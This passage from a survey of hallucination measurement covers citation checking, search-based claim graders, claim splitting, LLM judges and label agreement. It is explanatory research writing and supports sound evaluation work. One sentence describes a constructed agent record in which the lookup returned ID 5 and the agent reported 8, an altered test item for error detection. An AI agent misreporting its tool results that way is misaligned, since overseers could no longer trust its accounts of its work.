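| Model | Any failure | Reference fails | Reference is sound but does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
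| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3 | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 22.6 |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers. This accounts for almost all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement, because claims that go beyond a real source remained about as common as before. A reader who checked only that the works cited in its answers existed would accept 93.6 percent of the claims, and about half of those would lack support. For Opus 4.5 with search, about a quarter of the accepted claims would lack support.

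Opus 4.5's lower rate may reflect sources that are easier to access as much as greater care in using them. It cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from search results.

The number of citations is a poor guide to whether sources support an answer. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5 without search cited 734 different references at its lowest reasoning setting and 1,073 at its highest, but its hallucination rate hardly changed, at 46.2 and 44.8 percent. A repeated citation is not independent confirmation, because the model sees its earlier answers when it writes a new one. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer came up again later in the conversation.

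The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers by hand. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0 percent of references but only 87.9 percent of verdicts about content, where the two people agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. If the judge disagrees with people equally often on Opus 4.5's answers with search, people might mark anywhere from about 17 to 42 percent of the research claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 29.5 percent, depending on whether the judge wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts more claims. The difference between Opus 4.5's results with and without search is much larger than that uncertainty, so search clearly helps, although the exact rate of unsupported claims is uncertain.

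### Legal sources

Four-fifths of HalluHard's legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 assessment of leading AI legal research tools by Magesh, Surani and colleagues in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. Fan and colleagues chose question types that invite open-ended answers, including bar exam problems and questions about changes in the law. They tested general-purpose models on these questions, so the rates of 33 to 36 percent with search do not apply to the specialist products that Magesh and colleagues assessed.

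Changes in the law show why checkers need to confirm separately that a source is current. When a higher court overrules a decision, the old opinion remains in the law reports, word for word. If an answer cites that opinion for the old rule, the opinion exists and supports the answer, and the model may well have relied on it. The answer is still wrong about current law, and a checker would also need the later decision to catch the error.

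### Retrieval that changes with the wording

In many systems, a search program retrieves the source document, and the result can depend on how the user phrases the question. An employee who asks "When is the weekly team meeting?" might get a memo from March, while a colleague who asks "What time do we all meet on Tuesday?" might get the current calendar.

Ganesh and colleagues measured this effect on two sets of multiple-choice questions, Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, using several paraphrases of each question. They retrieved Wikipedia passages with BM25, a search program that ranks passages mainly by the words they share with the question. Adding these passages raised the number of questions that models answered correctly under nearly every paraphrase. Among the remaining questions, many that a model had previously got wrong in the same way each time now produced answers that varied with the wording.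 A smaller number changed from varied answers to the same wrong answer each time.

To find out why, Ganesh and colleagues counted the questions for which different paraphrases retrieved different documents. This happened much more often for questions with unstable answers than for the rest, which suggests that the search was a source of the instability. However, they did not check that the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning. A paraphrase that changed the question could change both the document and the answer, even if the search worked correctly. The models were also from 2024 or earlier, and a search program that compares meanings may be less sensitive to wording than one that matches words.

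Repeating the same question won't necessarily reveal this kind of instability. BM25 returns the same passages for the same words, so ten samples of one phrasing can all draw on the outdated memo and agree on 10:00. An operator has to reword the question to see the answer change. A groundedness checker also misses the problem if it compares each answer only with the retrieved document. It would pass 10:00 for the first employee and 11:00 for the second, although at most one of those times is right.

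## Checking claims against outside evidence, and proving them

Finding out whether the meeting starts at 10:00 or 11:00 requires evidence beyond the documents the assistant retrieved. Qi and colleagues sort automatic methods by where they get this evidence: a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, a live web search, or another language model's memory.

### From an answer to a score

Like a groundedness checker, a claim-level fact-checker splits an answer into self-contained claims, judges each one and totals the verdicts. But it has to search for its own evidence, so its verdicts depend on what the search finds.

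Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. The score of a single answer is

f = (claims that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims in the answer)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it doesn't decline. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. These systems are long out of date, but later graders still use the design.

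Checking one biography by hand cost about four dollars, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers. When ChatGPT judged the claims without any reference text, it scored InstructGPT's biographies at 82.1 percent, almost twice the human figure, and ranked Perplexity AI last. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, its estimate for InstructGPT fell to 47.6 percent, and its ranking of the three systems matched the human one.

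The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. It also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. A language model makes each claim self-contained, checks that it is relevant to the question, writes up to five search queries and then gives a verdict. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for a single claim. To stop very short answers from scoring well, Wei and colleagues combined precision with a form of recall. If S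 claims are supported and N are not,

precision = S / (S + N), recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where K is the number of supported facts that a reader would want. With K at 64, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores only 0.24, while one with 45 out of 60 scores 0.73.

Bang and colleagues point out that search results change, which makes it hard to compare SAFE scores from different dates. Song, Kim and Iyyer object in *VeriScore* that FActScore and SAFE both assume every claim can be checked, which isn't true of most writing, so their method extracts only verifiable claims. The problem had already appeared in FActScore's data, where five of the 30 "unsupported" Perplexity AI claims that Min and colleagues examined were subjective, such as praise for an actor that the system had copied from a newspaper quotation.

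### How the split changes the score

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) use a one-sentence biography to illustrate how splitting text into claims can go wrong: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Suppose the source is an encyclopedia entry that describes him as an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer.

| Split | Claims about Babbage | Supported | Score |
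|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Coarse | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Fine | Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Incomplete | Mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| With additions | The four fine claims; engineer; dancer | 3 of 6 | 50% |

Every row uses the same sentence and source. In the last row, the splitting program added two claims that are not in the biography. One is true and the other is false, so the score stays at 50 percent.

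Splitting a text into smaller claims makes it easier to see which part is wrong, but there is no natural place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson note in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists". Such trivial claims are nearly always true, so they raise the score. Splitting can also produce nonsense. One method that Wanner and colleagues tested turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia article is unlikely to support.

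These differences are large in practice. Wanner and colleagues applied six splitting methods to the same biographies, written by 12 models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography that were faithful to the text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and the FActScore changed too. They recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and got between 7,420 and 27,717 claims. The methods also disagreed about which sentences contained anything to check. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63 percent of sentences. The method that produced the most claims extracted something from nearly every sentence, while VeriScore, which produced the fewest, missed about a third of the sentences that the annotators had marked. An error rate per claim therefore means little without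 the splitting method used to produce it.

Making each claim stand alone is a separate source of error. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulation. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would then reject the claim even though it matched what he said on the podcast.

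To measure this, they wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched separately for both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the added context changed the verdict on 11.5 to 13 percent of claims, depending on the method. Some of these changes may reflect different search results. For another 8 to 10 percent, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short claim didn't support the full one. Suppose an answer calls Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy, and the extracted claim is that Miller "has been described as an architect". A page about a John Miller who designs buildings would support that claim.

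### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find evidence for a claim does not show that the claim is false. Of the 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined, Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. For example, one biography dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 2023, three years too late. The researchers rejected another seven after reading a whole page, often because the page lacked something it should have contained if the claim were true. Three were annotator errors, typically because the information was on a page other than the subject's own.

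A source's silence is strong evidence against a claim only if the source would probably have mentioned the claim were it true. One of the seven claims was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), and neither her page nor the film's mentioned it. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which an encyclopedia could easily leave out. Suppose both claims start with an 80 percent chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1, and that a search never finds support for a false claim. If the search misses a true film credit 10 percent of the time, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.1 and leaves a 29 percent chance that the claim is true. If it misses a true donation 80 percent of the time, finding nothing leaves a 76 percent chance.

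Many graders put claims that the evidence contradicts in the same category as claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. Metropolitansky and Larson counted a claim as "not supported" if the search returned no results. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) use three verdicts (support, refute and not enough information), but their main comparison merges the last two. The share of claims that such a grader doesn't mark as supported is therefore an upper limit on the share it has found to be false.

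### When the evidence misleads

A search may also return a page that repeats the falsehood. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) constructs such pages by rewriting a document to give a chosen wrong answer. It keeps the rewritten document only if a model confirms that it supports only the wrong answer and that its relevant statements agree with one another. A judge that reads only this document will find no inconsistency. If other websites have copied it, finding those copies in the search results adds no independent evidence.

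Sources can also conflict. In Wikipedia's article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala, a table listed one award for best debut director for the film *Kick*, but a sentence credited the film with several. According to Min and colleagues, the table was right, and the news article cited for the sentence didn't support it. A checker would have accepted the error if it had retrieved only the sentence, and would have needed a rule for choosing between the two if it had retrieved both. Wang and colleagues classify unresolved conflicts as "not enough information", which is cautious but again gives claims with conflicting evidence the same label as claims with too little.

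Collecting more evidence can make detection worse. With ten search excerpts per sentence, Wang and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o mini, caught 16.1 percent of the sentences that human annotators had not marked as supported. It caught 10.9 percent with twenty excerpts and 8.9 percent with passages from full web pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text interfered with its judgment. A second, narrower search on the parts still in doubt raised the share caught from 16.1 to 52.0 percent.

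The judging model can misread a page even when it has the right one. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize, but it was presented in 1922, so the relevant pages contain both years. The choice of judge also affects the balance between missed errors and false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' full system, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5.1 as the judge raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 56 to 80 percent, but it also raised the share of supported sentences wrongly rejected from 13 to 33 percent.

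### Search-using graders in 2025 and 2026

Newer graders are mostly designed to run fewer, better-chosen searches. FIRE (2025) stops searching once it can judge a claim. VeriFastScore (2025) searches once per sentence, then extracts and judges the claims together. EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' system, is a small model trained to group related claims, search only for groups it is unsure about, and keep notes to reuse for later claims.

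Zheng and colleagues compared these graders on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels. The last column shows how often each grader passed a claim that people had labelled unsupported.

| Grader | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 0 | 42.1% |
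| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 35.9% |

The number of searches has little to do with how well a grader catches unsupported claims. SAFE searched most and passed the largest share of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did better without searching than four of the graders that searched, although it passed 68.8 percent of unsupported claims on a second test set. Even the best grader in the table passed more than a third, so a "supported" verdict from any of them is weak protection against a particular error. The figures cover only claims that the program could match to an annotator's, so they leave out errors in claims that a grader failed to extract.

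### Altered facts, invented entities and agent records

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested how well 14 models detect errors in finished text. The main tests gave the models no search tool, so on factual text they had to rely on memory. There were three kinds of material, in English and Chinese:

- **Altered facts.** Half the passages were accurate. In the others, a model had changed details, for instance by giving Samsung's televisions the operating system of its rival LG.
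- **Invented entities.** Every passage described something that doesn't exist, in the style of an encyclopedia.
- **Agent trajectories.** These are records of an AI agent's plans, tool calls and results. In one altered record, a lookup returned the ID number 5 and the agent reported 8.

A model could also answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. The table gives results in percent, and every column except the last is for English. The share of invented entities flagged outright is derived from the published recall, which also gives half credit for "uncertain" answers.

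| Model | Altered facts, accuracy | Altered facts, uncertain | Invented, flagged | Invented, uncertain | Agents, accuracy | Agents in Chinese, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 93.2 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 0.9 | 87.8 | 12.2 | 72.1 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 92.0 | 72.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3 | 55.6 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 70.7 | 50.9 |
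| Qwen3 8B | 53.8 | 0.3 | 94.8 | 2.2 | 66.6 | 54.9 |

Because an "uncertain" answer earned half a point, a model that always gave one would score 50 percent on altered facts, the same as one that guessed. GPT-5 Mini scored 65.3 percent because it often answered "uncertain", but its definite answers were fairly reliable. About 84 percent of them were right, compared with 75 percent for GPT-5.4 and 92 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding the exact error was harder than noticing that there was one. GPT-5.4 scored only 42.9 out of 100 for locating the altered words, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73.0.

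Qwen3 8B, the weakest model in the table, flagged the most invented entities, at 94.8 percent. This set contains no real entities, so a program that flagged everything would get full marks. Qwen3 8B did little better than guessing on altered facts, so its high score here probably reflects a tendency to flag whatever it doesn't recognize. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 accepted none of the English inventions as real and mostly answered "uncertain", which is arguably the right answer when a model has no information about an entity and can't look it up.

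Agent records need to be checked for faithfulness, since all the evidence is in the record. Even so, the best result in English was 72.4 percent, and most models scored close to 50 percent in Chinese. The test itself may explain some of the shortfall, because in a manual check of a sample, only 84 percent of the Chinese alterations were judged valid, compared with 92 percent of the English ones.

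Qiu and colleagues also gave web search results to five Qwen3 models. The models became better at detecting, locating and correcting altered facts, generally by more than when they reasoned at length first, but the weaker models with search could still trail the best ones without it. The newest models in the study date from about spring 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. The study also used constructed errors, though the models' scores correlated strongly with their ability to detect natural hallucinations.

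### Machine-checked proof

Mathematical claims can be proved, which is a stronger standard than evidence. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident they were. A language model can invent steps, but the kernel will reject a proof that depends on an invalid one.

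In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the models found the proof on October 18, a Lean version followed the next day, and the company published both on October 26. Because there is a Lean version, readers can check whether the theorem holds without trusting the models or following every step of a long argument.

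The reader still needs to know that the theorem in the Lean file is the local smoothing conjecture. The kernel checks the proof of the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. Someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm, for example, that it covers every case in the conjecture and adds no extra assumption. This is far less work than checking the proof, but a mistake can be serious. If a formal statement accidentally covers only numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of it whatever it claims about them, because no such numbers exist.

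Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero. This harmless convention simplifies proofs, but it makes "1/0 = 0" a theorem. A reader also has to check which axioms a proof uses, because an author can add new ones. Lean can list them. Finally, a proof establishes only the theorem as stated. The local smoothing conjecture implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, but a Lean proof of local smoothing alone would not check those implications, which are separate theorems with their own proofs.

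If a model can't prove a statement, the statement may be false, or the proof may be too hard to find, just as a search can miss evidence that exists. Showing that the statement is false requires a counterexample or a proof of its negation.

### Rules written in logic

Some commercial tools apply similar methods to everyday answers. Amazon introduced one, Automated Reasoning checks, in 2024. An operator supplies a document such as a leave policy, and the tool helps turn it into logical rules. When an assistant answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same logical notation, and a program called a solver tests them against the rules.

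Suppose a company grants parental leave to employees with at least 12 months of service, and to nobody else. An employee writes, "I've been here 14 months. Do I qualify?" and the assistant answers yes. The solver looks for a way to satisfy three conditions together:

- An employee qualifies if and only if service ≥ 12 months.
- Service = 14 months.
- The employee does not qualify.

The answer follows from the rule and the stated length of service, because it can't be false if both are true. If the employee hadn't given a length of service, both yes and no would be consistent with the rule, and the solver could report that the answer is undetermined.

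This proof is conditional. It shows that an employee with 14 months of service qualifies under this rule. If the employee miscounted and has been there only ten months, the solver gives the same result and the answer is wrong. The same happens if the company changed the threshold to 18 months last week and nobody updated the rules. Errors can also enter in translation. If a model turned "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months", the solver would reject a correct answer for someone with exactly a year of service. The tool therefore establishes that an answer conforms to the rules, given the facts supplied, and an operator has to verify those facts separately, for example in the payroll records.

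### Why most claims admit evidence but not proof

Mathematicians choose their axioms, so a proof can start from premises that nobody needs to observe. A proof that a meeting starts at 11:00 needs premises about the world. A program could check with near certainty that the calendar lists 11:00, because the calendar is a finite record, and then prove that the meeting starts at 11:00 if the calendar is correct. But it can't prove that the calendar is correct, so the check establishes only what the calendar contains, not when people will meet.

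Claims that something doesn't exist are even harder to check. Searching a complete staff register can show that a name isn't on it, but searching the web can't show that nobody has that name, because the web is not a complete register of people.

Evidence can still make an empirical claim very likely. Suppose a meeting is equally likely to be at 10:00 or 11:00, and the current calendar and the organizer are each nine times as likely to give 11:00 if that time is right as if it is wrong. If the calendar gives 11:00, the odds in favour of 11:00 become 9 to 1. If the organizer independently confirms it, they rise to 81 to 1, a probability of about 98.8 percent. More independent confirmations would raise the odds further, but never to certainty. If the organizer had simply read the time from the calendar, the confirmation would add nothing.

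## Ground-truth labels and their errors

Testing a detector or training a probe requires answers already labeled right or wrong. The people and programs that assign these labels make mistakes.

### The theoretical case for labelled errors

True statements are easy to collect from encyclopedias and textbooks, but labelling errors takes work. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved that, in an idealized setting, a detector given only true statements usually can't identify hallucinations, but that detection becomes possible when it is also given labelled false statements.

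In this setting, a language is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. One of them, K, describes the real world, but the detector isn't told which one. At each step it receives a true statement (a member of K). An adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but must eventually include every member of K. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate, and whether the model can produce it. The model hallucinates if it can produce anything outside K. After each step the detector outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some step onward.

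The theorem states that a detector can always succeed exactly when some program, given the same stream of true statements, could always settle on K as the right candidate. The proof has two halves:

- **From identification to detection.** Once a program has settled on K, it can go through all possible statements in turn and check whether the model produces one that lies outside K.
- **From detection to identification.** Treat each candidate as if it were a model, and run the detector on it. The stream eventually rules out every candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually rules out every candidate that contains a false one. In the long run, the first candidate on the list to survive both tests is K.

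Identification is often impossible. Take the candidates {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all natural numbers, and a model that outputs every number. The model hallucinates if K is any of the finite sets, but not if K is the full set. An adversary can defeat any detector in this way:

1. Present 1 over and over. If this went on forever, K would be {1}, so the detector has to give the verdict "hallucinates" at some point.
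2. When it does, present 2 over and over. The stream now fits {1, 2}, so the detector has to give the same verdict again at some point.
3. Then switch to 3, and continue in the same way.

Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set and the model does not hallucinate. But the detector gives the wrong verdict infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right one.

The same problem is easy with labelled false statements, because the detector now receives every number marked true or false. If K is {1, 2, 3}, the number 4 eventually arrives marked false, and since the model outputs 4, the detector reports that the model hallucinates. If K is the full set, no number is ever marked false, so the detector keeps its default verdict that the model does not hallucinate. Karbasi and colleagues show that this strategy works for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection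 whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

For some infinite collections, K can be identified without seeing any false statements. If the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies K. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as an impossible case, but the error does not affect their theorem.

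The theorem is further from everyday detection than its title suggests. It classifies a whole model as hallucinating if the model makes even one false statement. Current language models are already known to meet that condition, and an operator wants to know which answers are wrong. The theorem's setting also has no prompts and no time limit, and nothing indicates when the detector's verdicts have become final.

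Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold when examples are drawn at random rather than ordered by an adversary. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved a related result for random samples in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They showed that, for most collections, a large class of models can't learn both to avoid false statements and to cover all the true ones. Labelled false statements remove that obstacle too.

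The impossibility result assumes that the detector's only information about the real world is a stream of true statements, so it doesn't apply to an operator who can check statements against another source, such as a calendar. The possibility result assumes that the detector eventually receives a label for every possible statement, so the detector only has to look them up. Together, the results are an argument for collecting labelled errors, but they don't show that a few thousand, or any particular number, would be enough to teach a detector to recognize new ones. The possibility result also assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens if some of the statements marked false are true, which is a common problem in practice.

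### How evaluators produce labels

Many tests use questions with short reference answers. A model answers the questions, and the evaluator labels each answer, usually by comparing it with the reference in one of several ways.

- **People** read each answer and may look up claims that the reference doesn't cover. This is slow and expensive.
- **Word overlap** needs only a short program. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has m words, the answer a words and the reference r words, the score is 2m / (a + r).
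- **Embedding similarity**, as in BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words, so that synonyms count as similar.
- **Entailment models** judge whether the answer follows from the reference.
- **LLM judges** read the question, the reference and the answer, and label the answer according to written instructions. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 decide whether each short answer meant the same as the expected one.
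- **Construction** reverses the order. The evaluator writes a false answer, or has a model write one, so the label exists from the start.

Word overlap can fail badly on short answers. If the reference is "The meeting starts at 11:00", the wrong answer "The meeting starts at 10:00" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8. The correct answer "11:00" scores 0.33. Researchers have used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, counting higher scores as correct. Both thresholds accept the wrong answer, and 0.5 also rejects the right one.

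Any comparison with a reference tests whether the reference supports a claim, and a short reference leaves many true claims unsupported. For example, the reference answer to a trivia question about which city the River Yarra flows through is "Melbourne". A model answered Melbourne and correctly added that the city is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which the reference does not support.

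### Cohen's kappa

Evaluators usually check a set of labels by having someone else label the same answers and measuring the agreement. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 answers as wrong, but only 5 of those answers are the same. They agree on 90 answers, the 5 that both marked wrong and the 85 that both marked right. But two people who each marked 10 answers as wrong at random would agree on about 82, because they would both mark most answers as right.

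Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. In the example, p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa depends on how common errors are. If two annotators each mark half the answers as wrong and agree on 90% of all answers, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can be high even when annotators share a misconception and agree on wrong labels.

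### Supported or correct

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues at the University of Helsinki measured how much labels change with the labelling method. They had three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, answer the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts).

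One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and consulting outside sources when the reference was not enough. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris, the capital of France" is acceptable under the labelling rules, but "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is false. "I am not sure" is not a hallucination. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa = 0.81).

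Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. The support instruction defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and told the judges not to use outside knowledge. The correctness instruction counted only claims that contradict the reference, contradict each other or are false in a specific detail. It stated that a claim does not contradict the reference just by being absent from it.

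The table gives the results for Llama's 300 answers, of which the human annotator marked 134 as hallucinations. A false alarm is an answer that only the judge marked as a hallucination, and a miss is one that only the annotator marked.

| Judge | Kappa, support | Kappa, correctness | False alarms / misses, support | False alarms / misses, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 110 / 1 | 20 / 13 |
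| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 27 / 16 | 17 / 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.53 | 0.76 | 70 / 3 | 15 / 21 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.54 | 0.66 | 58 / 13 | 23 / 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.57 | 0.59 | 52 / 14 | 23 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.48 | 96 / 12 | 42 / 35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 59 / 36 | 13 / 85 |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotator on 63 percent of the answers under the support instruction, compared with 47 percent expected by chance. Under the correctness instruction, it agreed on 89 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The judge, answers and references were the same both times. The effect was larger on Mistral's answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of those 300 answers under the support instruction, for a kappa of 0.02, and its kappa rose to 0.62 under the correctness instruction.

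GPT-5.4 was following the instruction when it flagged true additions, so its low scores don't show that it is a poor judge of support. Claude Opus 4.7's labels were much closer to the human labels under the same instruction, perhaps because it applied the rule less literally, but Valjakka and colleagues did not establish the cause. Both were leading models at the time, so an evaluator can't predict from a judge's general ability how it will apply an instruction.

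The correctness instruction was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on the 900 answers with a short and a long version of each of the two instructions.

| Instruction | Kappa, short version | Kappa, long version |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by at least 0.30 at both instruction lengths. Lengthening the instruction had little effect on the correctness version and made the support version worse.

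Another experiment tested whether true additions cause the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol shorten 140 answers that both annotators had accepted, deleting everything except the core answer without adding or changing any words. For example, it kept "J.D. Salinger's most famous novel is 'The Catcher in the Rye'" and deleted the three sentences about the plot and reception. People who saw neither the references nor the judges' labels checked the shortened answers and rejected two.

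The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16. Under the support instruction, GPT-5 mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9 percent) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2 percent). Shortening changed 45 answers from flagged to accepted and 4 from accepted to flagged. Elaboration therefore explains more than half of these false alarms, but GPT-5 mini flagged 28 answers in both forms, so there must be other causes.

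The older labelling methods agreed less with the human labels. The entailment model had a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05 at its standard threshold, and nearly all of its errors were false alarms, as expected from a strict test of support. ROUGE-L reached 0.35 to 0.47 and BERTScore 0.32 to 0.49, even though Valjakka and colleagues tuned the thresholds for both on human labels. The ROUGE-L thresholds that best fitted the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in other papers. Answers of several sentences share few words with a one-word reference, so a threshold that suits short answers can reject almost every long one.

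The study's answers come from three small models released in 2024, and larger models may elaborate differently or make subtler errors. The judges' scores measure agreement with one main annotator, whose labels nobody corrected after the second annotator disagreed, so a judge lost credit whenever it was right and the main annotator was wrong. A length limit also cut off 258 of the 900 answers. With the correctness instruction, GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.79 on complete answers but 0.56 on truncated ones. The second annotator's agreement with the first fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.75.

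### Validating an LLM judge

With a well-written instruction, the best judges come close to a second human annotator on short answers. Across all 900 answers, Claude Opus 4.7's error counts under the correctness instruction give a kappa of about 0.75, compared with 0.81 between the two people. That agreement is good enough for many purposes, but it may not hold for other material.

Answer length is one reason. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Longer answers contain more claims that the reference doesn't cover, and a judge without a search tool has to check those from memory. For example, if the assistant gives the correct starting time but adds the wrong room, a reference that contains only the time can't be used to check the room. The judge may also make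 the same factual errors as the model it is judging.

A judge can pass a simple check that it understands its instructions and still miss most hallucinations in real answers. Valjakka and colleagues gave all seven judges six clear-cut cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one, and every judge got all six right. Under the same correctness instruction, Llama 3 8B then missed 117 of 153 hallucinations in Mistral's real answers.

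Valjakka and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a judge's labels with human labels on a small sample before using the judge's labels as ground truth. The sample has to resemble the material the judge will label, and the people have to apply the intended criterion. If they labelled whether answers were supported, close agreement with them doesn't establish that the judge can label whether answers are true. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. Even with 300 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the kappa between the two annotators ran from 0.73 to 0.88. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can also use them to correct an overall hallucination rate.

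### Metrics that disagree with people

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of automatic metrics, using four datasets and 37 models of up to 70 billion parameters. It tested agreement with existing labels on two of the datasets, BEGIN and HaluEval, whose responses came from other, mostly older systems. The table summarizes five comparisons, three from BEGIN and two from HaluEval. The judge and Critic give yes-or-no labels, so the table reports their class-weighted F1. The other metrics give continuous scores, so it reports their area under the precision-recall curve. The two types of score are not directly comparable, but the paper puts chance at about 0.5 for both.

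| Metric | How it works | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | LLM judge | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Critic | Entailment classifier trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
| Q² | Generates questions from the response and compares answers | 0.68 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | Embedding similarity to the source | 0.65 | 0.43–0.83 |
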